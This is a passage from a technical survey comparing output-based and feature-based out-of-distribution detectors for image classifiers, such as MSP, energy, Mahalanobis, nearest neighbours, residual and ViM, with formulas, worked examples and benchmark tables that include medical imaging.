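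Suppose a last layer keeps ten of the 512 directions. If the useful direction is among them, the same kind of distance computed from the ten logits has an AUROC of about 0.86, much better than the distance computed from all the features. If it is not, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance. Whether discarding the other 502 directions helps or harms the detector therefore depends on whether the layer keeps the useful one, and nobody knows in advance which one that is.

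A similar problem occurs in real networks. Li and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to how much the ID features vary in each direction, on four ImageNet networks. They computed principal components, the directions of greatest variation, from ID and OOD features together and kept the number of components that gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by more than ten points on average, but a deployed system couldn't use this method because it requires the OOD images. The choice of components also didn't transfer between OOD datasets. For one vision transformer, the 32 components chosen for the new classes in ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those classes but significantly worsened detection on Textures and on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs.

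Discarding directions can help even when examples of both groups are available for training. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a classifier that has to separate two bell-shaped clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. It estimates the centre of each cloud from $n$ training examples and assigns a new point to the nearer centre. Its probability of error is approximately

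$$\mathcal{Q}\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{\left(\frac{d}{2S}+1\right)\frac{1}{n} + \frac{d}{4S}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2} + 1}}\right),$$

where $\sqrt{S}$ is the distance from each true centre to the midpoint, in standard deviations, and $\mathcal{Q}(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$.

With $\sqrt{S} = 1.5$, 2,000 dimensions and 100 examples per cloud, the formula gives an error of 26%. Reducing the data to 1,000 dimensions without shrinking the distance between the centres lowers the error to 20%. With unlimited training data, the error would be 6.7% either way. The reduction adds no information, but it leaves the classifier fewer coordinates to estimate. Turgeman and Tirer prove that, under this approximation, such a reduction lowers the error for any finite number of training examples when both clouds have the same number. They also find that removing noise from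 CIFAR-10 images before classification makes a ResNet-18 more accurate.

This result shows that logits can be easier to use than features, but not that they will be. The reduction in the theorem preserves the difference between the two groups, but a classifier's last layer preserves differences between the known classes, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that those differences also separate known from unknown inputs.

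We can also describe the problem by counting only the information that a given kind of detector can use. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of encrypted messages, which contain the sender's plans but are useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. It concludes that computation can create usable information, "invalidating the famous data processing inequality". *Data Checklist* (2024) uses the same measure but holds that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The second description is more accurate because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity that need not obey it.

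Suppose ID inputs have the features (4, 1, 0) and OOD inputs are split evenly between (4, 1, 9) and (4, 1, −9). The features are enough for perfect detection, but no linear detector can separate the two groups, because the ID point lies between the OOD points. Taking the absolute value of the third feature discards its sign and lets a linear detector separate them.

### When both kinds of score fail

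A difference between ID and OOD inputs can also survive in the features but be too small for standard scores to use. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, studied networks trained on images of a single kind, such as satellite pictures or tissue slides. Training concentrates the features of these images in a small subspace that separates the classes. Under certain conditions, the distance between the distributions of ID and OOD scores is at most

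$$\lVert W \rVert\,\varepsilon + L\,\eta\,\tau,$$

where $\varepsilon$ measures the difference between ID and OOD features inside the subspace, $\tau$ is the typical length of the features outside it, and $\eta$ is the most that the last layer can multiply that outside length by. $\lVert W \rVert$ is the corresponding maximum for any direction, and $L$ is at most 1 for energy and at most 2 for MSP. If the directions outside the subspace change no logit at all, then $\eta = 0$ and only the difference inside the subspace counts. With $\lVert W \rVert = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.02$, $\eta = 0.01$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the average energies of ID and OOD inputs can differ by at most 0.021.

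A small bound doesn't prove that detection will fail, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every ID input had an energy of −5.00 and every OOD input −4.98, the AUROC would still be 1. A small bound suggests poor detection only when the scores within each group vary by much more than the bound, as they normally do.

Yang, Kar and colleagues derive a similar bound for the distance to the nearest training features. When ID and OOD features both have small components outside the subspace, those components add little to the distance, so switching from logits to features may not help much. These components usually still carried a signal. On the six datasets with the most concentrated features, they were larger on average for OOD features than for ID features in 28 of 30 data splits. Yang, Kar and colleagues claim only that standard distances give this signal too little weight,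 not that no score could use it.

### What the encoder has already removed

A ResNet-50 has already reduced the image by the time it produces features, from 150,528 numbers for an ImageNet photograph at the usual size of 224 × 224 pixels to 2,048. By the same inequality, no score computed from the features can recover what the encoder removed. If an OOD image and an ID image produce identical features, they also receive identical scores.

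The layers inside the encoder have null spaces too. If adding noise to a picture changes the hidden activations only within a layer's null space, all later layers give the same result. Cook and colleagues show a picture with heavy added noise that their network could not distinguish from the original. Their general formula is too loose, because it requires the hidden activations of the noise, passed through the network alone, to lie in a null space. Hidden layers are nonlinear, so those activations can differ from the change the noise causes when it is added to the picture.

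If every training image is a satellite picture, the properties that distinguish satellite pictures from other photographs are the same for all classes, so training does little to make the encoder keep them. In Yang, Kar and colleagues' measurements, a ResNet-50 trained on satellite images had 2,048 features but an *effective rank* of only 8.1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the variances along the principal components, with the variances scaled to add up to 1. It is 8 when eight directions share all the variance equally.

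DINOv2, a vision model trained without class labels on many kinds of images, kept much more of this information. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, a detector using its features accepted only 1.1% of OOD images from other domains, but 81% of images of new classes from the same domain. The images therefore contained enough information to identify the other domains, but the classifiers' encoders did not keep enough of it. When Yang, Kar and colleagues added a training objective that made a ResNet-50 imitate the parts of DINOv2's features unrelated to the classes, the share of images from other domains accepted by a nearest-neighbour score fell by 12.9 percentage points on average.

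New classes can be a problem for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that perfect detection is impossible in general when the ID and OOD distributions overlap. An encoder can create such an overlap in the features even if no image could belong to both distributions.

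The encoder's filtering can also help an output-based score. Unfamiliar images often lack the patterns that the encoder learned to extract, and Pearce and colleagues found that such images tend to produce shorter feature vectors or unusual combinations of features. When the constants $b_k$ are zero, halving the features has the same effect on softmax as doubling the temperature. In the three-feature example, shrinking (4, 1, 0) to (2, 0.5, 0) lowers MSP from 0.95 to 0.82. MSP can therefore fall for an unfamiliar object that activates the learned features only weakly, even though the network was never trained to recognise unfamiliar objects.

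## Scores computed from the features and how they compare

A feature-based detector reduces hundreds or thousands of features to one number, so its designer has to decide in advance which departures from the training data should count most. The main detectors each weight these departures differently. Most of the comparisons below test how well detectors flag a single OOD image, and two also test error detection.

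### Distance to the training features

The Mahalanobis detector treats the features of each class as a bell-shaped cloud. An engineer runs the training images through the network and averages the features of each class $k$ to get its centre $\mu_k$. One covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, records how widely features spread around their class centre in each direction. The score of a new image is its squared distance to the nearest centre:

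$$d(z) = \min_k\, (z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k)$$

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, split this distance into one term per direction. If $u_i$ are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training features along $u_i$, then

$$(z - \mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_k) = \sum_i \frac{\big(u_i \cdot (z - \mu_k)\big)^2}{\lambda_i}.$$

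A departure therefore raises the score more in a direction where the training features vary little. If the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a feature vector 2 units from the centre scores 1 along the first direction and 16 along the second. This weighting can expose a departure that does not show in the logits, such as the features (4, 1, 9) in the earlier example, where the third feature was close to 0 for every training image. It also makes the detector fragile, because a direction with near-zero variance can dominate the sum. Engineers usually add a small constant to the variances to prevent this.

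The *relative* Mahalanobis distance takes the Mahalanobis distance to each class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training features. This largely cancels any deviation that is equally unusual for every class.

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid assuming any particular shape for the classes. They found that the features of each class failed a statistical test for a bell-shaped distribution. Their detector stores the features of every training image, each divided by its own length. It divides the new image's features by their length too, measures the distance to every stored vector and uses the $k$-th smallest distance as the score:

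$$r_k(z) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} - \tilde z_{(k)} \right\rVert,$$

where $\tilde z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored vector. Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100.

Dividing the features by their length leaves only their direction. If a training image has the features (4, 1, 0), then after normalisation (4, 1, 9) is 1.08 away from it, but (2, 0.5, 0) is at distance zero, even though halving the features lowers MSP. Sun and colleagues nevertheless found normalisation essential, and report that a plain nearest-neighbour distance on an ordinary classifier's features performed poorly.

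They compared several scores on the same ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. These are the percentages of OOD images accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images:

| Score | House numbers | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 59.7 | 45.2 | 54.6 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 57.7 |
| Energy | 54.4 | 10.2 | 27.5 | 55.2 | 42.8 | 38.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 9.2 | 67.7 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 83.5 | 37.9 |
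| Nearest neighbours | 28.0 | 18.5 | 24.7 | 26.7 | 47.8 | 29.2 |

Nearest neighbours has the best average but isn't the best on any single dataset. Mahalanobis is the best of the four scores on three datasets and the worst on the other two. It accepts 6% of the iSUN images and 68% of the LSUN images, although both datasets contain scenes. Energy is the best on the two datasets where Mahalanobis is worst, so the feature-based scores don't have a general advantage here.

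Changing how the network was trained made a bigger difference than switching from Mahalanobis to nearest neighbours. With a contrastive loss, which pulls together the features of images from the same class, a nearest-neighbour detector accepted 11.1% of OOD images and a Mahalanobis detector accepted 16.5%. Part of this improvement may come from longer training, since the contrastive network trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary one for 100.

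### Departures from the familiar directions

Two other scores measure how much of the feature vector lies outside a chosen subspace. The null-space angle, or NuSA, uses the weights of the last layer to choose it. Write $z^W$ for the part of the features that determines the logits. The score is

$$\text{NuSA}(z) = \frac{\lVert z^{W} \rVert}{\lVert z \rVert},$$

the cosine of the angle between the features and the subspace that the logits depend on. Low values suggest an OOD input. The features (4, 1, 0) have a NuSA of 1, while (4, 1, 9) has 4.12/9.90 = 0.42, an angle of about 65 degrees.

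Cook and colleagues designed NuSA as both a training term and a score, for a small fully connected network that took a larger network's features as input. In their tests on CIFAR-10, with five classes known and five unknown, nearest neighbours and two other standard detectors did better than NuSA. The published method is also hard to follow, because its training term lowers the ratio for training images, while its test treats a low ratio as a sign of an outlier.

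Wang and colleagues computed the ratio for the last layer of BiT, a ResNet variant already trained on ImageNet. On Textures, NuSA had an AUROC of 95.50%, compared with 81.1% for energy and 79.8% for MSP. This is good evidence that directions that don't affect the logits can contain a strong signal. The ratio also depends on the part of the features that does affect the logits, but the logit scores, which use only that part, did much worse.

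NuSA can be misleading for a network whose training images vary widely in the null space. In the earlier example, where a network maps tabby cats to (4, 1, 9) and black cats to (4, 1, −9), NuSA is 0.42 for every cat and 1 for an unfamiliar input at (4, 1, 0), so the unfamiliar input would look more familiar than the cats.

The *residual* score avoids this by choosing its subspace from the training data. It finds the $D$ directions along which the training features extend furthest, which together form the *principal subspace* $P$, and measures the length of whatever lies outside:

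$$\text{Residual}(z) = \lVert z^{P^\perp} \rVert$$

In the example with tabby and black cats, the third direction belongs to $P$, so the cats get low scores. For BiT, Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000, which leaves 1,048 of the 2,048 directions outside $P$. The null space of a full-rank last layer would also contain 1,048 directions, but not necessarily the same ones. The residual's AUROC on Textures was 97.7%, slightly higher than NuSA's.

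Both scores did much worse on the plant and animal photographs in iNaturalist. The residual's AUROC fell to 76.8%, while MSP's was 87.9%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the scores being *class-agnostic*, meaning that they ignore which known class an image resembles. That information may be needed to tell an unfamiliar plant from a familiar one. The iNaturalist images also had the smallest residuals of the four OOD datasets, averaging 4.65 in length, against 8.16 for Textures.

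Zöngür et al. (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that the subspace a classifier hardly uses helps detect large shifts, because training for classification leaves it mostly unaffected. For near-OOD images, that subspace interfered with methods that modify the activations, and these methods did better using only the subspace that matters for the decision. A designer who doesn't know which kind of shift to expect has a reason to use both subspaces.

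### Adding the residual to the energy

*Virtual-logit matching*, or ViM, combines the two parts by turning the residual into the logit of an imaginary extra class. A residual may be on a very different scale from the logits, so Wang and colleagues first multiply it by a constant:

$$\ell_0 = \alpha \lVert z^{P^\perp} \rVert, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{average maximum logit}}{\text{average residual}},$$

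with both averages taken over training images. They then add $\ell_0$ to the list of logits and apply softmax. The probability of the imaginary class is the score:

$$\text{ViM}(z) = \frac{e^{\ell_0}}{e^{\ell_0} + \sum_k e^{\ell_k}}$$

Suppose the average maximum logit is 4 and the average residual is 1, so $\alpha = 4$. An image with logits (4, 1) and a residual of 1 gets a ViM score of 0.49. If another image has the same logits but a residual of 2, its virtual logit is 8 and its score is 0.98. MSP and energy would each give both images the same score. A typical ID image, like the first one, can have a ViM score close to one half, so the score is not the probability that an input is OOD, and the threshold has to be set using ID data.

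Rearranging the formula shows what the score combines. Because $1/\text{ViM} - 1 = \sum_k e^{\ell_k} / e^{\ell_0}$,

$$-\log\left(\frac{1}{\text{ViM}} - 1\right) = \alpha \lVert z^{P^\perp} \rVert - \log \sum_k e^{\ell_k}.$$

The left side always increases with ViM, so the two rank images in the same order. ViM is therefore equivalent to a scaled residual minus the log-sum-exp, which equals the scaled residual plus the energy.

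Wang and colleagues tested ViM with ImageNet as the ID data. The table gives AUROCs in per cent. OpenImage-O is a varied set of 17,632 photographs that people checked individually, and ImageNet-O contains images selected to fool OOD detectors. KL Matching is an output-based score that compares an image's probabilities with the average probabilities for each class. ReAct caps large feature values before computing the energy.

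| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-O | BiT average | ViT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 87.9 | 84.2 | 57.1 | 77.3 | 89.4 |
| Energy | 81.1 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 63.6 | 78.5 | 94.9 |
| KL Matching | 86.9 | 93.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 90.9 |
| Residual | 97.7 | 76.8 | 80.6 | 81.6 | 84.1 | 92.9 |
| ReAct | 90.6 | 91.5 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 84.5 | 95.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.3 | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.4 | 86.6 | 96.0 |
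| ViM | 98.9 | 89.3 | 91.5 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 96.2 |

On BiT, ViM averaged 90.91%, compared with 86.62% for Mahalanobis, the best existing method. Energy alone reached 78.5% and the residual alone 84.1%, so each contributes something the other lacks.

ImageNet-O strongly influences these averages, and the way its images were selected may have handicapped output-based scores in particular. Without it, KL Matching, an output-based score, averages 89.6% and beats Mahalanobis, the best purely feature-based score, at 88.7%. ViM still leads with 93.3%, but its lead shrinks from 4.3 points to 2.9, and ReAct becomes the runner-up. The results are stronger evidence for combining logits and features than for preferring features, although Li and colleagues found in 2025 that hybrids do not reliably win.

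### Transformers with fewer features than classes

ViT-B/16, the vision transformer in the last column, has 768 features and 1,000 ImageNet classes. If its last layer has full rank, no direction in feature space leaves every logit unchanged. NuSA is then 1 for every image, so it cannot detect out-of-distribution images.

The residual still works because its subspace comes from the training features. For such networks, Wang and colleagues suggest using a subspace with between a third and two thirds as many directions as there are features. They used 512 directions for the ViT, which leaves 256 outside the subspace, and report that the results changed little over a wide range of values.

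ViM also needs a small approximation. It measures features from the point where every logit is zero, but with 768 features and 1,000 logits, such a point generally doesn't exist. Its formula then gives the point where the logits are closest to zero in the least-squares sense. The approximation affects only the residual, because the energy term uses the network's actual logits.

The last layer of such a network removes no information, so the residual can only use the same information differently. ViM outperformed energy by 1.3 points on the ViT and 12.4 points on BiT. This fits the idea that BiT's last layer discards more, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The ViT was first trained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger collection with many more classes, and nearly every score did well on the ViT.

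DeiT also has 768 features but was trained only on ImageNet. Mahalanobis had an average AUROC of 85.0%, and energy had only 72.8%. If the last layer has full rank, lost information cannot explain this 12-point gap, so energy must have been a poor summary of the logits. KL Matching, which uses only the softmax probabilities, reached 83.5%. A large advantage for a feature score therefore does not show that the outputs lack the relevant information.

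ViM had the best AUROC on DeiT too, at 85.3%, almost six points higher than MSP. However, MSP did better at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, where it accepted 66.4% of OOD images and ViM accepted 70.0%.

### Distance to the decision boundary

Another group of scores measures how far the features would have to move before the classifier changed its label. If $y$ is the predicted class and $k$ another class, the distance to the boundary between them is

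$$\frac{\ell_y - \ell_k}{\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert}.$$

This distance is a gap between two logits divided by a quantity that is fixed after training, so it adds no information beyond the logits. The fDBD score therefore divides it by $\lVert z - \mu \rVert$, the distance from the features to the average training feature $\mu$. In the three-feature example, (4, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 9) are both 2.12 from the cat–dog boundary. If $\mu$ is (2.5, 2.5, 0), the first scores 1.00 and the second 0.23, which makes the second look less familiar.

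Demirel, Fumero and Locatello (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles*, argue that this division introduces a term that hardly separates ID from OOD inputs, citing a comparison of CIFAR-10 with Textures. They instead use the angle at $\mu$ between the features and the nearest point on the boundary. The score is the largest such angle over all the other classes, and a small value suggests an OOD input. Across nine ImageNet networks, the score accepted the fewest OOD images on five and ranked in the top three on all nine.

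### How the ranking depends on the job and the network

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested many of these scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network that they trained from scratch, and on a vision transformer pretrained on a large dataset, which they fine-tuned. The ID data came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They used a separate model, CLIP, to measure how far each OOD dataset was from the ID data, and grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far.

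They ranked the scores in each test, using AURC and AUGRC, and identified groups at the top whose members were statistically indistinguishable. These scores appeared there most consistently:

| Job | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting errors on ID images | MSP, generalised entropy | MSP, generalised, Rényi and collision entropy |
| Detecting near-OOD images | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |
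| Detecting mid-OOD images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Detecting far-OOD images | NNGuide, fDBD, CTM | GradNorm, kernel PCA, ViM |

NNGuide adjusts the energy according to the training features nearest to the image's features. CTM compares the direction of the image's features with that of a typical member of each class. GradNorm measures the size of the gradient that the output produces in the network's weights. Kernel PCA resembles the residual score but uses curved rather than flat subspaces.

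Softmax-based scores rank highest for ordinary errors on both networks, but otherwise the best choice depends on the network. On the convolutional network, scores that use the features rank higher as the shift gets larger. On the transformer, CTM loses most of its advantage and other methods lead. Several of the leading scores, including NNGuide and ViM, combine features with outputs, so their high ranks can't be credited to the features alone. Ranks also don't show how much better one score is than another.

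Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the differences to neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink towards a single point. They argue that after collapse, an ID image's features point almost exactly towards its class centre and an OOD image's features fall between the centres, so CTM can separate them easily. The fine-tuned transformer had collapsed less, so its class centres were less useful for separating ID from OOD images. Their explanation is plausible for the comparison between networks, but it doesn't account for all the results. They describe the convolutional networks for both CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet as close to collapse, yet energy and maximum logit do well on CIFAR-10, while CTM and NNGuide do well on Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes, 10 in CIFAR-10 and 200 in Tiny ImageNet, may matter as much.

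The transformer's earlier training may have included some of the categories used as OOD in the tests, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier did not check this exhaustively.

### Why the Mahalanobis distance works on some networks and not others

The ranking can change even when the architecture stays broadly the same. Janiak and colleagues studied Mahalanobis detectors on many transformers, with ImageNet as the ID data and five OOD datasets. They removed directions from the distance calculation one by one. Detection needed only the few directions in which the training features vary most for some networks, but nearly all of them for others. For one ViT, detection worked best using mainly the directions with the least variation. A large average difference between ID and OOD images in many directions didn't guarantee good detection, since the scores within each group can vary widely.

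Two properties of the ID features correlated with how well the detectors worked. The first is *local intrinsic dimension*, an estimate of how many directions the features spread in around a typical image, based on how quickly the distances to successive neighbours grow. The second is how steeply the variance within classes falls from the largest direction to the smallest, which Janiak and colleagues measure as the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the variances. They multiplied the dimension by the absolute value of this slope, and networks with a lower product tended to accept fewer OOD images.

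They also changed the lengths of the features without changing their directions, using

$$\phi_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert^{\beta}}.$$

Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives them all a length of 1, as in the nearest-neighbour detector. With $\beta = 0.5$, feature vectors of lengths 4 and 9 shrink to lengths 2 and 3. The best $\beta$ differed between networks and between OOD datasets, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues therefore chose $\beta$ for each network from the same two properties, without OOD data.

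These are the percentages of OOD images accepted at the 95% threshold, averaged over 12 transformers and five datasets, with three of the transformers shown separately:

| Score | ViT | ViT-L | DeiT3 | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 53.7 | 44.8 | 56.7 | 52.7 |
| Maximum logit | 40.7 | 29.8 | 64.3 | 53.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.7 | 34.3 | 37.0 | 40.1 |
| ViM | 36.1 | 25.0 | 37.5 | 38.2 |
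| Mahalanobis, $\beta = 0$ | 35.7 | 25.3 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| Mahalanobis, $\beta = 1$ | 38.7 | 28.2 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| Mahalanobis, chosen $\beta$ | 35.8 | 25.3 | 35.5 | 35.3 |

The three networks shown were all pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Plain Mahalanobis beat both MSP and maximum logit on all 12 transformers, the most consistent result in favour of a feature score in these comparisons. But its advantage over maximum logit ranged from under 5 points to almost 30, and nearest neighbours did worse than maximum logit on two of the networks in the table.

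Choosing $\beta$ improved the average by 1.9 points over leaving the features alone but by only 0.7 over always using $\beta = 1$. The selection rule also weakens the proposed explanation. When Janiak and colleagues compared networks, those with a *lower* product did better, yet for most networks the rule picks a value of $\beta$ at which the product peaks. They acknowledge that a pattern across networks need not hold within a single network. The product seems useful for predicting detection, but it is still partly unclear why it works.

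### Medical images

Feature scores have their clearest advantage in medical imaging. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, compared 24 detectors on three benchmarks, with classifiers for cells in tissue slides, surgical instruments in endoscopic video, and brain scans of people with and without Alzheimer's disease. Near-OOD images included other tumour types, other instruments and brains with strokes or tumours. Many also came from a different scanner, hospital or species. These are the AUROCs on near-OOD images, in per cent:

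| Score | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 91.8 | 97.1 | 99.5 | 96.1 |
| ViM | 62.7 | 81.1 | 98.4 | 80.7 |
| Residual | 65.8 | 77.0 | 96.7 | 79.8 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 63.2 | 76.5 | 96.2 | 78.6 |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6 | 55.4 | 97.7 | 71.6 |
| MSP | 55.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 53.2 |
| Energy | 56.9 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 48.8 |

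MSP and energy were close to chance, and energy was worse than chance on the surgical videos. The classifier was often more confident on unfamiliar instruments than on familiar ones. Its average probability was 79% for ID images it labelled as graspers, but 94% for robotic instruments from another dataset. The features of these unfamiliar instruments mostly fell near the grasper class, which seems to have served as a default label.

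A hybrid score can inherit this failure. On frames with a medium amount of surgical smoke, energy had an AUROC of only 23.7%, and ViM did noticeably worse than the residual alone. But averaged over medium and heavy smoke, ViM did better than the residual, with 72.4% against 57.1%.

Each of the three classifiers worked with a single kind of image, and Yang, Kar and colleagues expect both distances and logit scores to lose sensitivity in that situation. The surgical results fit their argument that standard distances give too little weight to directions outside the main subspace. Nearest neighbours, which treats all directions alike, was only slightly better than chance there, while Mahalanobis and the residual, which emphasise directions with little variation, did much better. The brain-scan results don't fit the argument, because nearest neighbours did as well as the others. The classifiers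 started with weights from ImageNet or general video, which may have preserved useful features.

On ImageNet, Gutbrod and colleagues found the opposite tendency, with scores based on logits or probabilities usually performing better. They suggest that the features of medical images form more compact groups because the images vary less and fall into fewer classes, but they leave the exact cause open. The medical ID test sets also contained only 251, 427 and 181 images, too few to justify the number of decimal places reported.

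An operator in a hospital may care more about wrong diagnoses than about unfamiliar images. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, tested both jobs. They trained classifiers on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then used images with rulers or annotations as OOD data. These objects don't change the correct diagnosis, so the shift is covariate. The table gives AUROCs in per cent, first for detecting the objects and then for separating correct from incorrect diagnoses:

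| Data and network | MSP, OOD | Mahalanobis, OOD | MSP, errors | Mahalanobis, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 49.3 | 76.9 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet-18 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 66.3 | 52.7 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 52.4 | 72.5 | 62.4 | 52.2 |

The Mahalanobis score was over 20 points better at finding the unfamiliar objects in every case, but worse at finding errors. The gap on errors was only two points for one network but more than ten for both ultrasound networks. Even the better scores for errors were weak, with AUROCs of 62% to 66%.

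Anthony and Kamnitsas also removed the ruler or annotation from each of the 478 OOD images, by covering it with nearby pixels, to see how the object had affected the diagnosis. The object sometimes made the network more confident, perhaps because it resembled a pattern that the network had learned to associate with a disease. Some diagnoses were correct only when the object was present, and these made up a larger share of the OOD predictions that passed an MSP threshold than of all OOD predictions. Accepting such predictions improves MSP's score in a test of error detection, even though they could easily be wrong at another hospital.

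Applying a Mahalanobis threshold and then an MSP threshold made the remaining predictions more accurate, and fewer of them depended on the unfamiliar object, but the system rejected more images.

### Reading several layers

All-layer Mahalanobis, the best detector in the medical comparison, computes a Mahalanobis distance at each layer it uses, rather than only on the last features, and takes a weighted sum of the distances. Early layers respond to edges, colours and textures, some of which later layers discard because they are irrelevant to the label. A change of scanner or staining can therefore be obvious in an early layer but nearly invisible in the last features.

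Gutbrod and colleagues warn that the detector's average of 96.1% is misleading. The detector separated ID tissue almost perfectly from a tumour type from another species, scanner and institution. It did much worse on a tumour type that shared all three with the ID tissue and differed only in cell type. Much of its success on near-OOD images therefore came from covariate shift. It also had an advantage over most other scores, because it learned how to weight the layers from validation data that included OOD images from the same sources as the test.

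Earlier layers can also make detection worse. When Wang and colleagues added them to the Mahalanobis distance for BiT, its average AUROC fell from 86.6% to 56%. The rulers and annotations in Anthony and Kamnitsas's study, however, are simple visual marks, so the Mahalanobis results in the table above come from an early layer. Combining distances from several early layers raised the AUROC on the skin images from 76.9% to 80.7% with ResNet-18, but did not improve error detection.

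*Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) found that the number and choice of useful layers depend on both the network and the data. CLIP's layers differ greatly, so combining them can add information. In some other networks, both neighbouring and distant layers are more alike. The best combinations were similar across tests with the same ID dataset but differed between ID datasets, and no fixed set of layers worked well everywhere. An engineer might therefore be able to choose the layers once for each ID dataset, but would have to choose again after retraining the classifier for a different task.

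## How much of the error lies in the output and how much in the features

A detector can miss an unfamiliar image for two reasons. The encoder may give it the same features as a familiar image, in which case no score computed from the features or the logits can distinguish the two. Or the features may differ in a way that the score doesn't use or gives too little weight. Comparing two scores can't show which reason applies, because both scores may be poor. Pearce et al. and Li et al. tried to measure how much each reason contributes to the error.

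### Why confidence works at all

Ordinary training doesn't reward low confidence on unfamiliar images, yet softmax confidence reached AUROCs of 75% to 99% in the benchmarks that Pearce and colleagues surveyed. Their explanation combines the nearly even spacing of the class vectors with the encoder's filtering, which tends to give unfamiliar images short feature vectors or unusual combinations of features. If the class vectors have length 1, the top probability is roughly

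$$\text{MSP} \approx \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\exp\!\left(-\lVert z \rVert \left(\cos\theta + \frac{1}{K-1}\right)\right)},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the features and the nearest class vector. The length $\lVert z \rVert$ measures how strongly the image activates the learned patterns, and $\cos\theta$ measures how closely their combination resembles a known class.

Suppose there are ten classes, and a familiar image has features of length 8 with a cosine of 0.9. Its MSP is 0.997. Halving the length lowers the MSP to 0.86, and changing the direction so that the cosine falls to 0.4, at the original length, lowers it to 0.87. The formula is a simplification, because it keeps the other angles fixed when the largest cosine changes.

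Pearce and colleagues tested whether the spacing matters by fixing the class vectors of a small network in several arrangements and training the rest of the network on three classes of handwritten digits. Accuracy was about 99.5% in every arrangement. But the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing as OOD was high only when the vectors were evenly spaced or learned. Even spacing leaves a larger low-confidence region between the classes where unfamiliar images can fall.

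They tested the filter by training a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and then giving it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified with the highest confidence were noisy but contained recognisable parts of digits.

Pearce and colleagues argue that a familiar two-dimensional picture, which seems to conflict with these results, is misleading. In that picture, a classifier becomes more confident as a point moves away from the training data. In two dimensions, the obvious way to move far from the data is to magnify a training point, which also magnifies its features. Photographs have bounded pixel values, so an unfamiliar photograph isn't a magnified version of a familiar one. A two-dimensional input also gives the encoder almost nothing to filter.

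The filter can still fail. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing, one of which was ankle boots. Handwritten digits consistently produced the features of ankle boots, and the network labelled them as boots with high confidence.

### Dividing the shortfall

To find out how often this happens, Pearce and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on five datasets of small images, using the other four as OOD data each time. They compared predictive entropy with a density model of the features, a mixture of as many bell-shaped clouds as there are classes. An OOD image gets a high entropy only if its features fall near a boundary between classes. The density model can flag it anywhere outside the training clouds. Pearce and colleagues therefore charged the difference between the two AUROCs to the softmax, and whatever the density model still lacked to *feature overlap*,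 where ID and OOD images share the same features. All figures are percentages or percentage points:

| Training data | Entropy | Density model | Charged to softmax | Charged to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3 | 99.5 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Clothing | 88.7 | 98.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9 | 93.2 | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6 | 82.5 | 2.0 | 17.5 |
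| Average | 88.4 | 92.6 | 4.2 | 7.4 |

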